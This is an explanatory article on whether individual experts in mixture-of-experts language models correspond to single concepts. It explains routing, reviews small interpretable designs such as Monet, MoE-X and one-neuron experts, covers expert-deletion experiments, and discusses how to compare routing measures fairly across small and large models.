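# Does the interpretability of individual experts persist in large mixture-of-experts models?

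## What is an expert, and what would make one interpretable?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. The idea goes back to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues combined a set of experts with a gating network that weighted their answers, but every expert still ran on every input. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces how the design developed from there. Shazeer and colleagues later ran only the highest-scoring experts, which let designers add experts without adding much computation per input. GShard, a multilingual model with more than 600 billion parameters, then applied the design to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The mixture-of-experts design is now a mainstream choice for large language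 models with public weights.

Engineers adopted the mixture-of-experts design mainly to save computation, but it also interests people who study how networks work. For every token, the model makes a discrete choice of sub-networks, and anyone who has the weights can record that choice. If each expert handled one recognisable concept, the record would be a readable summary of the processing. In some models of up to a few billion parameters, researchers have found individual experts that correspond to one concept. It is much less clear whether such experts exist in models a hundred times that size, partly because people mean different things when they call an expert interpretable.

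### One layer, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer of an ordinary transformer, attention mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single feed-forward network with a set of experts.

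Each expert is a small feed-forward network. It multiplies its input vector by weight matrices to get a list of intermediate values, called neurons, then multiplies those by another matrix to produce a vector of the same length as the input. In OLMoE, a small open model, each expert has 1,024 neurons and 6.3 million weights, according to *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026).

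Which experts run depends on the router, a small linear map. The router stores one vector $e_i$ for each expert $i$, and the expert's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state $h$. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (hence "top-k" selection) and ignores the rest. It turns the $k$ remaining scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted outputs of those experts to the hidden state. With $K$ for the set of selected experts and $E_i(h)$ for the output of expert $i$:

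$$s_i = e_i \cdot h, \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in K} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad h' = h + \sum_{i \in K} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

This is the version in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open models that select four experts per token. (Strictly, the router and the experts read a rescaled copy of $h$, and the sum goes back onto $h$ itself.)

Suppose a toy layer has four experts, of which two run, and a hidden state of two numbers, $h = (1, 2)$. If the router's four vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), the scores are 1, 2, 3 and −1, so experts 2 and 3 run, with weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. If expert 2 returns (−1, 4) and expert 3 returns (2, 0), the weighted sum is 0.27 × (−1, 4) + 0.73 × (2, 0) = (1.19, 1.08), and the new hidden state is (2.19, 3.08). Expert 1 had a positive score but contributed nothing. Expert 2 produced the whole change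 in the second coordinate, although its weight was little more than a third of expert 3's, so a router weight is a poor measure of how much an expert did.

Many models also have shared experts, which bypass the router, run on every token, and add their outputs to the sum. Li explains that they are meant to keep knowledge that all tokens need on one always-active path, so that the routed experts (the ones the router selects) don't each have to learn it. The Qwen3 models don't use shared experts. Models also differ in how they weight the experts' outputs. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a sigmoid function maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, and the layer then divides that value by the total over the selected experts.

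Without correction, training can collapse onto a few experts, so developers push the router towards an even load. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which adds a penalty to the training objective. Another method, used in DeepSeek-V3, adds a bias to each expert's score and raises that bias when the expert is underused and lowers it when the expert is overused. Training therefore imposes the even load, and Li cautions that an even load does not necessarily indicate useful specialisation.

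### Why the parts of a network resist labels

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time usually works poorly, because most neurons in ordinary language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A unit that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. The standard explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes as storing more concepts than a network has dimensions, in directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

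For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Measuring one feature then also picks up −0.5 times the strength of any other that is present, which does little harm as long as two features seldom occur together. But no axis of the plane belongs to any one feature, so a researcher who inspects the axes finds that each responds to a mixture of features.

A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train after the fact to reconstruct each hidden state from a few active features in a much longer list. These features are often easier to name than neurons. But each layer needs its own autoencoder, and Herbst and colleagues note that this takes a great deal of computing power across a whole model. If the router already sorts tokens into coherent groups, the expert itself might serve as the unit of explanation, with no extra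 network to train.

"Monosemantic" can describe a neuron or an expert. An OLMoE expert whose 1,024 neurons were all perfectly monosemantic could still represent 1,024 unrelated concepts. Evidence that neurons inside experts are more monosemantic than neurons elsewhere is relevant, but it does not by itself show that an expert as a whole represents a single concept.

### Four claims behind one word

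Calling an expert interpretable can mean that its inputs fit a label, that its outputs fit a label, that removing it has the effect the label predicts, or that no other expert performs the same function. A study may support one of these claims without testing the others.

An expert's inputs are the easiest to examine. A researcher runs text through the model, collects the tokens that the router sends to the expert, and looks for a description that covers them. A good label should fit most of the tokens the expert receives, and the expert should receive most of the tokens that fit the label. Load balancing makes this harder. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so under an even load each expert receives one token in eight. Herbst and colleagues give closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, as an example of a task that an expert may perform, but tokens that specific make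 up less than an eighth of ordinary text. If an expert has an average load, such a label can describe only some of the tokens it receives, perhaps those for which the expert has a high weight or a large output. Researchers should state which tokens a label is meant to cover.

Knowing exactly which inputs an expert receives is not enough to know what it does with them. Herbst and colleagues stress that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to act. The vector it returns may be close to zero. To examine an expert's output, researchers multiply this vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn the final hidden state into scores for the next token, and see which words the expert makes more likely. The method depends on the addition in the layer equation, which allows the final hidden state to be split into one contribution per component. It misses the effect of an early expert's output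 on later layers, which may be the main reason that expert matters. An expert's input and output labels can both be correct and still differ. For example, an expert could run on the names of countries and promote the names of their capitals.

Removing an expert gives a causal test of its label. The experimenter blocks the expert and measures how the model's predictions change on text the label covers and on other text. If the label is right, predictions should get worse mainly on the text it covers. The result may also depend on whether the layer uses the next-ranked expert instead or rescales the weights of those that remain. A small effect is hard to interpret. In their pruning study *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) kept only about two thirds of the experts selected for each token, dropping those with the lowest weights, and preserved 98.8% of performance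 on average across nine models. This suggests that an expert's selection for a token is weak evidence that the model needed it. It does not show that any particular expert is dispensable, because the dropped experts varied from token to token.

The remaining criterion is uniqueness, or whether any other expert does the same work. Suppose two experts do exactly the same work and the router sends tokens to both. Each could have accurate input and output labels, yet removing either one might change almost nothing, because the other would still do the work. Only removing both would reveal their function. Conversely, a model may degrade badly without a particular expert even though that expert's work fits no concept a person could name.

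How much of this a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Accurate input labels are enough to detect when a model is processing a certain topic. To remove a capability by deleting an expert, a researcher needs the effect of removal to match the label and needs to know that no duplicate remains. A fairly demanding standard is the concept-aligned expert, whose inputs, outputs and causal effect all fit the same concept. Counts of which tokens go to which experts cannot establish this on their own, however large the sample.

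### How large is large?

The table gives each model's total parameters (all its weights), its active parameters (the weights it uses for any one token), the number of layers with routed experts, and the number of routed experts in each of those layers. Most of the figures come from the developers' documents: OpenAI's model card, the DeepSeek-V3 report, *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the Kimi K3 model card from Kimi, the model team of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures for OLMoE come from *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Those for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from Chen and colleagues, except for the layer count, which comes from the model's published configuration.

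| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Routed layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 (plus 1 shared) | 8 | 58 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 256 (plus 1 shared) | 8 | 75 |
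| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 (plus 1 shared) | 6 | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 (plus 2 shared) | 16 | 92 |

Below, "large" refers to the models in the lower four rows, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and dozens of routed layers. The number of experts is one obstacle to studying them. OLMoE has 1,024 routed experts in total, few enough for a patient person to look at each, while DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 and Kimi K3 has 82,432.

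Larger models also differ in other ways. Routing sparsity, the fraction of a layer's experts that run on a token (lower is sparser), falls from 12.5% in OLMoE to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3 and under 2% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Experts also get larger, though not steadily. Based on the published dimensions, each expert has about 6.3 million weights in OLMoE, 44 million in DeepSeek-V3, 66 million in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33 million in Kimi K3. gpt-oss-20b is three times the total size of OLMoE but has half as many experts per layer and the same routing sparsity. Any of these factors could cause a difference between a small model and a large one, so a fair comparison needs measures of routing that do not depend on the number of experts.

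The two largest models also depart from the textbook layer. In DeepSeek-V4, the first three routed layers have no learned router. A fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's identity alone, so the same token always goes to the same experts, whatever the context. This purely token-level routing is a useful test of the claims above, because one can list all of an expert's inputs, yet they need not correspond to any concept, since the hash function does not depend on meaning. DeepSeek-V4 also keeps four parallel copies of the hidden state and mixes them at every layer, instead of adding each output to a single vector.

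Kimi K3's router is still a linear map, from a hidden state of 7,168 numbers to 896 scores. However, *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how the layer compresses the hidden state to 3,584 numbers before the routed experts process it, then expands the result with a matrix that those experts share. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model's layers can also draw selectively on earlier layers instead of summing them all equally. Methods that assume plain addition when reading an expert's output would need adapting to give reliable results for either model.

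Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish expert counts, routing rules or weights for their leading closed models. Without the weights, outsiders cannot record which experts run or remove one. The evidence about experts therefore comes from open-weight models, which are now large and capable but slightly behind the frontier. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) places its model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, and both of those closed models have since had stronger successors.

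## In which small models have single-concept experts been found?

Most reports of single-concept experts come from models designed to produce them. The largest of these models has 4.1 billion parameters, and most have well under two billion. Their designers altered the standard layer so that each expert, or each neuron inside it, would specialize more narrowly, usually by making the experts very small and very numerous. To test the result, a few removed single experts, while others only looked at the tokens an expert receives. The most striking removals involved tens of thousands of experts at once.

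### How the designs make experts narrow

If a layer has only a few experts, each has to handle many unrelated things. Adding more experts should help, but memory is the main obstacle. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) avoided storing the experts separately by building them all from the same $R$ components, mixed in different proportions. If a layer has $N$ experts, each a matrix that turns $I$ numbers into $O$ numbers, storing them in full takes $N \times I \times O$ weights, while this method takes only $R(N + I + O)$. With 1,024 experts, 768 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 512 components, that is 1.4 million weights instead of 786 million. They used these layers mainly in image classifiers, but also trained a language model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with 256 experts per layer.

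Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, pushed the number much further. Their language models have 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters, with 262,144 experts in every layer. Each layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and any input half can combine with any output half:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, and $U_i$ turns it into 12 to 24 neurons, depending on the model. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and squares the rest, and $V_j$ turns the neurons back into a vector of the hidden state's length. Since $i$ and $j$ each run from 1 to 512, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. The router scores the two sets of halves separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its two scores. (A second version, which performs slightly better, joins two half-width experts side by side.) During training,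 one penalty spreads tokens evenly over the halves and another pushes the router towards confident choices.

Unusually, Monet builds the experts in each layer from only 1,024 separately trained parts, each shared by 512 experts. The models also reuse each routing decision for four layers, so a numbered expert in the results is a set of four sub-networks.

The smallest possible expert has one neuron. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built such "rank-1" experts into language models of 76 to 84 million parameters, with eight layers of 1,024 experts each, and trained them on Wikipedia articles. Each expert consists of two vectors, $r_i$ and $w_i$:

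$$E_i(h) = \mathrm{SiLU}(r_i \cdot h)\; w_i$$

The dot product measures how strongly the hidden state points along $r_i$. SiLU, a smooth function that nearly cancels negative values, then determines how much of $w_i$ the expert adds. Ternovtsii and Bilak also changed the router, which compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers and selects the experts whose stored vectors are closest in direction to the compressed state.

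*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, which has eight large experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. To make each expert sparse internally, MoE-X uses ReLU, an activation function that sets negative neuron activations to exactly zero. The router picks the two experts that it estimates will activate the fewest neurons for a token. In the paper's chess-playing models, the two selected experts have 4,096 neurons between them. On average, about 166 of these were active with ReLU, compared with about 4,091 with a more common activation function.

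### Labels for inputs and outputs

Park and colleagues illustrate Monet's experts by listing the tokens with the highest router scores. One expert's list consists of US states. Another, in the 4.1-billion-parameter model, contains the last token of "Maxwell" and of "Einstein". Two experts in the 1.4-billion-parameter model respond to the token "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other at the start of "Bayesian", so they must be responding to more than the token.

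Some of the labels seem to fit their experts only loosely, though. In the list for the "Bay Areas" expert, seven of the ten tokens are "Water", from names such as the San Diego County Water Authority. The "chemical compounds" expert has high scores on SO2 and Na2, but also on "Formula F1" and the hormones T3 and T4, so it may simply respond to letters followed by a number. Park and colleagues also had a chat version of the model describe its own experts. For one whose listed tokens all come from the word "cartilage", the model's descriptions included a thin protective membrane. They acknowledge that they have checked these descriptions only by example. A list of top-scoring tokens also leaves out the tokens an expert receives at lower scores. Oldfield and colleagues' evidence from text is also selective, because they chose by hand the experts they show for compound adjectives and comparison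 operators.

In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) checked experts more systematically, using models closer to the standard design. They compared two models of about 295 million parameters, each with four layers of 256 experts and 256 neurons per expert. One model had an ordinary linear router and the other a router based on direction. For nearly every expert, they took the ten tokens most over-represented among its inputs. Three AI models then scored how well the ten belonged together, without seeing where the tokens came from. Average scores ranged from 5.8 to 7.3 out of 10, and the type of router made almost no difference. The judges classed 44–54% of the experts as specialists in syntax (punctuation, suffixes, function words) and only 18–37% as specialists in a topic.

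Experts can therefore receive fairly coherent inputs without being single neurons or having a special router, at least in a small model trained on Wikipedia. But an expert with a coherent list of typical tokens can still receive tokens that don't fit the list. In one test sentence about a film, a router gave "film" a weight of 0.95 on an expert whose typical tokens include "film" and "movie", but "reviews" went mainly to an expert whose typical tokens are a hyphen, "und" and a percent sign.

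The finding that identical tokens use 86% different experts in different contexts comes from the one-neuron models and is based on one word in two prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank". Their model selects experts in three successive rounds within each layer. In the first two rounds, the experts common to both contexts made up 14.3% of all those used in either, which leaves 86% that differ. This measure makes the difference sound larger than it is, because for sets of equal size, a 14.3% overlap means that a quarter of the experts selected in one context were also selected in the other. In the third round, half were.

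Routing in this model clearly depends on more than the token. It may depend on what "bank" means, or only on the neighbouring words, which also differ between the two prompts. Comparing two differently worded sentences that both use "bank" in the financial sense would help to separate these explanations.

The output of a one-neuron expert is unusually easy to label because the expert always adds a multiple of the same vector. One list of promoted words therefore covers its whole direct effect on the prediction, whereas an expert with a thousand neurons can add a different mixture for each input. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes the names of European capitals. But only about 15% had a list that fits a single category. Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such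 as verb stems into suffixes, 12% promoted very common tokens and tokeniser artefacts, and 65% were moderately polysemantic.

Ternovtsii and Bilak nevertheless describe their experts as monosemantic by construction. The construction guarantees that each expert has one input direction and one output direction, but under superposition a single direction can still pick up several concepts. Experts can also carry meaning jointly. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report about a project with similar one-neuron experts, gives an example in which one expert alone stands for a dog, another alone for a cat, and both together for a bird. Labeling each expert separately would miss the bird. The project's author, whose models run up to 12 experts per layer on each token, agreed that this could be happening and proposed to test for it.

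### Removing experts

Oldfield and colleagues ran the most direct test of single experts, on images. They fine-tuned two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINO, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then deleted one expert at a time and recorded the accuracy on every class. If accuracy on class $c$ was $y_c$ before the deletion and $\hat{y}_c$ after it, the relative loss is $d_c = (y_c - \hat{y}_c)/y_c$. An expert that serves exactly one class has a loss of 1 on that class and 0 on all others. Each expert's score is its distance from that ideal, where $c^*$ is the class with the largest loss:

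$$p = \sqrt{(1 - d_{c^*})^2 + \sum_{c \neq c^*} d_c^2}$$

An expert scores 0 if removing it eliminates accuracy on one class and leaves the other classes unaffected, and about 0.71 if removing it halves accuracy on each of two classes. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. In one model with 32 experts, a single expert processed images of alligators, limousines and a quilt.

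This is good evidence that individual experts can have narrow causal roles, and that adding experts can make those roles narrower. However, part of the trend is nearly unavoidable, because 1,024 experts can cover 1,000 classes at one class each and 32 cannot. The average also leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing. The method needs a ready-made list of classes, which ImageNet has and ordinary text does not.

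For text, the nearest equivalent is the work on one-neuron experts. Blocking a single "temporal" expert lowered the probability of time words by 34% on prompts where they were expected, and blocking a "geographic" expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for discourse words had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak also blocked randomly chosen experts and found no effect, but this is a weak control, since a random expert out of 1,024 is unlikely to be among the few in use. Rewriting the geographic expert's output vector provided a better control. It cut the probability of place words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on unrelated ones.

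The largest numbers come from steering, in which the experimenters push the router towards a chosen expert. Steering towards the temporal expert raised the probability of time words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. The median increase was 56% for geography and about 20% for the legal and military categories. The push also changes the scores of every other expert in the layer, so these figures are weaker evidence about the chosen expert than they seem. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards the temporal and geographic experts in the same layer together, the temporal effect fell from 567% to 41%, and they attribute the interference to this side effect. Steering two experts in different layers caused little interference.

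In the same study, the drop stayed at about 34% when the experimenters blocked the temporal expert along with up to 99 of its neighbours, so no neighbour seems to have been compensating for the missing expert. This is limited evidence that the expert is unique, because it covers one expert on selected prompts, but none of the other studies comes as close to testing whether an expert has a duplicate.

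Monet's removal experiments deleted all of a subject's experts at once. Park and colleagues took 14 subject areas from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice that for any other. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which has about 1.57 million experts, they deleted between 11,045 experts (for the "other" category) and 118,407 (for history). Roughly two thirds of the experts did not meet the criterion for any subject and counted as generalists.

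The deletions lowered the score on the target subject by 2.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.4 for "other" to 5.5 for chemistry. Scores on non-target subjects mostly changed less. The effects are selective but small. The model scores about 35% overall, compared with 25% for guessing, and the 4.1-point loss in engineering is six questions out of 145.

The results for programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues trained a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model on code and measured pass@100, an estimate of how often at least one of 100 attempts at a problem passes its tests.

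| Language | Experts deleted | Share of all experts | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 3.6% | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 3.4% | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | 81,945 | 5.2% | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 3.1% | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 4.1% | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 11.1% | −9.1 | −1.4 |

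After its Python experts were deleted, the model answered one Python exercise with a shell script and another with something resembling C. JavaScript had by far the most experts to delete, yet its performance fell the least, so a large number of apparent specialists does not mean that the model depends on them.

Park and colleagues deleted the experts whose routing scores rose most with the toxicity of the text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the chance that at least one of 25 replies was toxic fell from 93% to 77% when 4.1% of experts were deleted, with no loss in average performance on eight benchmarks. Deleting 14.4% reduced that chance to 56% and lowered average performance by about one point.

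These tests are causal, but they were done on groups of experts. An expert that runs twice as often on Python as on any other language may still be used for much else, and a group of 57,162 such experts could have a combined effect specific to Python even if few of them fit one concept. "Python" and "history" are also much broader concepts than "US states". Monet's only evidence about single experts is the lists of top-scoring tokens.

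Park and colleagues tried the same test of subject specialisation on OLMoE, a standard model larger than any Monet, and none of its experts met the fairly lenient twofold criterion. They instead deleted the expert most active on each subject, which lowered scores across many subjects. Deleting the expert most active on chemistry lowered the biology score by 6.7 points, while deleting the one most active on biology lowered it by only 1.7. Comparing these deletions with Monet's is not quite fair, because they chose Monet's experts for being selective and OLMoE's for being active.

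### Narrow neurons inside broad experts

Yang and colleagues measured the interpretability of neurons, not experts, in MoE-X, which often appears alongside Monet as an interpretable mixture-of-experts model. They trained small models on the written moves of 16 million chess games. The true state of the board is known at every move, so one can check whether a neuron tracks a property such as the presence of a particular piece on a particular square. Their "coverage" score measures how well the best single neuron for each property detects it, averaged over all properties. A second score measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons.

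| Model (same number of active parameters) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all of the gain in coverage comes simply from using a mixture of experts. This fits what Herbst and colleagues found across twelve models, that units in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept at a time. The special features of MoE-X mainly improve reconstruction, and most of that improvement comes from ReLU, since the reconstruction score was already 0.829 with ReLU and an ordinary router.

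Monet does worse here than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because its experts share halves, which prevents them from working independently. Park and colleagues could still be right, since a group of 16 neurons might correspond to one concept even if no neuron in it does so alone. But the result is a reason not to take Monet's interpretability for granted, particularly as the evidence for its single experts is so informal.

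Yang and colleagues also trained two MoE-X models on ordinary text, with 180 million and 555 million active parameters. A language model described each of 1,000 random neurons, then used the description to predict which passages would activate the neuron. By this measure, the smaller MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one did better. These results are good evidence for the claim about inputs at the level of neurons. The only sign that MoE-X's experts have their own themes is a plot of the chess model's weights, in which the neurons of four of the eight experts form visible clusters.

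### What the large models lack

The designs with the best evidence for single-concept experts use tiny experts. The table compares the number of weights per expert in these designs and in standard models, calculated from the published dimensions.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Weights per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron experts | 84 million | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Monet (largest) | 4.1 billion | 262,144 | about 147,000, shared with other experts |
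| 256-expert models | 295 million | 256 | about 262,000 |
| MoE-X (largest) | about 1.8 billion | 8 | 8.4 million |
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 64 | 6.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 256 | 44 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 896 | 33 million |

An expert in DeepSeek-V3 has about 300 times as many weights as one in the largest Monet, and over 20,000 times as many as a one-neuron expert. Among the small designs, only MoE-X has experts about as large as OLMoE's, and it is also the only one whose interpretability claims are about neurons rather than whole experts. Even Kimi K3 has fewer experts per layer than the one-neuron models.

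Monet and MoE-X are also designed to produce interpretable experts. Monet penalises unconfident routing during training, and the MoE-X router favours sparse experts. Developers of large models aim for performance and efficiency, so any single-concept experts in those models would be a by-product.

No published model of these designs appears to exceed Monet's 4.1 billion parameters. Memory is no longer the main obstacle, since Monet's parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts. But Monet loses the computational saving that made mixture-of-experts models popular, because it runs all of its expert halves on every token and then gives most of them a weight of zero. Its 1.4-billion-parameter version needs slightly more computation than a dense model of similar size. At all three sizes, Monet also scores slightly lower on average than dense models trained on the same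 data. A developer with the budget for a very large model has little reason to accept both drawbacks.

Later projects have also used small models. *Interpretable by Construction* covers only models under a billion parameters and does not yet claim single-concept experts. It calls for a successful test at 8 billion before the approach is trusted at hundreds of billions. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, worked at 1.4 billion parameters and did not try to make the experts meaningful. They gave the routers a separate running memory, so that an auditor can trace how earlier layers influenced a later routing choice through that memory, whatever the experts do. DeepSeek-V3, the smallest of the large models, has more than 160 times as many parameters as the largest Monet.

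## How can a small model and a large one be compared fairly?

Most routing measures vary with the number of experts, even when the experts' meaning does not change, so the same raw score means different things in a small model and in DeepSeek-V3.

### Counting the experts that two tokens share

Researchers often study what a router responds to by comparing the experts it selects for two tokens, such as the same word in two sentences. The simplest measure is the raw overlap, the number of experts $o$ that appear in both selections, usually given as a share of the $k$ experts selected per token. Jaccard similarity instead divides $o$ by the number of distinct experts across both selections, $2k - o$. If the two selections share half their experts, the raw overlap is 50% and the Jaccard similarity is one third in any model.

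Chance alone produces some overlap, though, and the amount depends on the model. If two selections of $k$ experts from $N$ are random, each expert in one has a $k/N$ chance of being in the other, so the selections share $k^2/N$ experts on average. Mixtral 8x7B, a 47-billion-parameter model from Mistral, selects 2 of 8 experts, so random selections share a quarter of their experts on average. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, selects 8 of 256, so the average is about 3%.

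To compare such models, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, subtract the chance overlap and rescale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

A score of 0 means that two selections overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that they are identical. If two selections within each model share half their experts, DeepSeek-R1 has 4 shared experts against 0.25 expected by chance, for a score of 3.75/7.75, or about 0.48. Mixtral has 1 shared expert against 0.5 expected, for a score of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The same raw overlap is therefore further above chance in the larger model.

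Dividing the formula through by $k$ shows that the correction depends only on $k/N$, the routing sparsity. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b are equally sparse, so both would score 0.43 in this example. The measure is very coarse for Meta's Llama 4 models, which select one routed expert per token. Each pair of tokens scores either 1 or slightly below 0, so only averages over many pairs are informative.

### When some experts are busier than others

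The chance term $k^2/N$ is correct only if all experts run equally often. If expert $i$ runs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, two unrelated tokens share $\sum_i p_i^2$ experts on average. That sum is smallest when all the fractions are equal, so uneven use always raises the overlap between unrelated tokens.

The error can be large. If a layer selects 8 of 256 experts, but 4 experts run on every token and the other 4 places rotate evenly among the remaining 252, two unrelated tokens would share about 4.06 experts. The formula would give 0.49, which is as high as the DeepSeek-R1 score in the example above, although this layer's routing has nothing to do with meaning.

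Load balancing during training limits imbalance between experts over large batches of mixed text, but not on any particular set of test prompts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts have equal routing weight and near 1 if a few have almost all of it. The coefficient reached 0.91 in OLMoE on exam questions. They recorded routing mainly at the last token of each question, which may exaggerate the inequality compared with running text, but many routing tests use prompts that are just as uniform.

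A better baseline is the overlap between randomly paired tokens from the same test set, which accounts for how often each expert runs. Subtracting one score from another also helps, as in Olson and colleagues' main result, which is the difference in score between pairs of sentences in which a word keeps its meaning and pairs in which it doesn't. The subtraction cancels the overlap expected by chance, so uneven use of experts cannot create a gap where none exists. Uneven use can still distort the size of the gap, which matters when comparing models.

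How often an expert runs can also inflate other measures. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts that hold many of the neurons important for a subject also receive more text on that subject. The median correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across six models. When they divided each neuron's importance by the number of tokens its expert had processed, the range fell to 0.16–0.38. The relationship held in all six models, but much of its apparent strength came from how often each expert ran.

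### Comparing an expert with its layer

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the mix of tokens an expert receives departs from the average for its layer. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and recorded the share of each cluster in the expert's input, $P$, and in the layer average, $Q$. With $M$ as the midpoint of the two distributions, the divergence is

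$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common. For example, if code makes up 10% of a layer's tokens and 50% of one expert's, the divergence is about 0.15.

When load is even, sparser routing raises the maximum possible divergence between an expert and its layer. Each OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens. Even if it received every token from some clusters and none from the others, those clusters would make up an eighth of the text, and its divergence could not exceed about 0.72. Each DeepSeek-V3 expert processes only one token in 32, so its divergence could reach 0.90.

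Small samples also raise the score, because an expert that receives few tokens will differ from the average by chance. In a sample of a million tokens, an OLMoE expert receives 125,000 on average and a Kimi K3 expert about 18,000. With 5,000 equally common clusters, experts that received tokens at random would score roughly 0.007 in OLMoE and 0.05 in Kimi K3. The second figure is close to the 0.065 that Herbst and colleagues report for the inputs of a real OLMoE expert. They correct for this by subtracting the score of a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random. The subtraction does not remove the difference in the highest possible score.

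### Scoring a label

Researchers usually test a label by having a language model use it to predict which held-out examples the expert was active on. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the expert's active examples that the model identifies. The two are usually combined into F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 depends heavily on the share of test examples that are positive. A label that matches 80% of an expert's examples and 10% of all others has an F1 of 0.84 if half of the test examples are positive, 0.68 if 15% are, and 0.33 if 3.1% are, which is the natural frequency for an expert in DeepSeek-V3.

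Herbst and colleagues tested labels on 10 positive and 10 negative examples per expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, to approximate how often an expert runs in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. They point out that always answering "active" earns an F1 of 0.67 on the first test and 0.26 on the second, and that scores from the two are not directly comparable. If researchers matched the share of positives to each model's routing sparsity, F1 would fall as routing became sparser, even for labels of equal quality. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately would avoid this.

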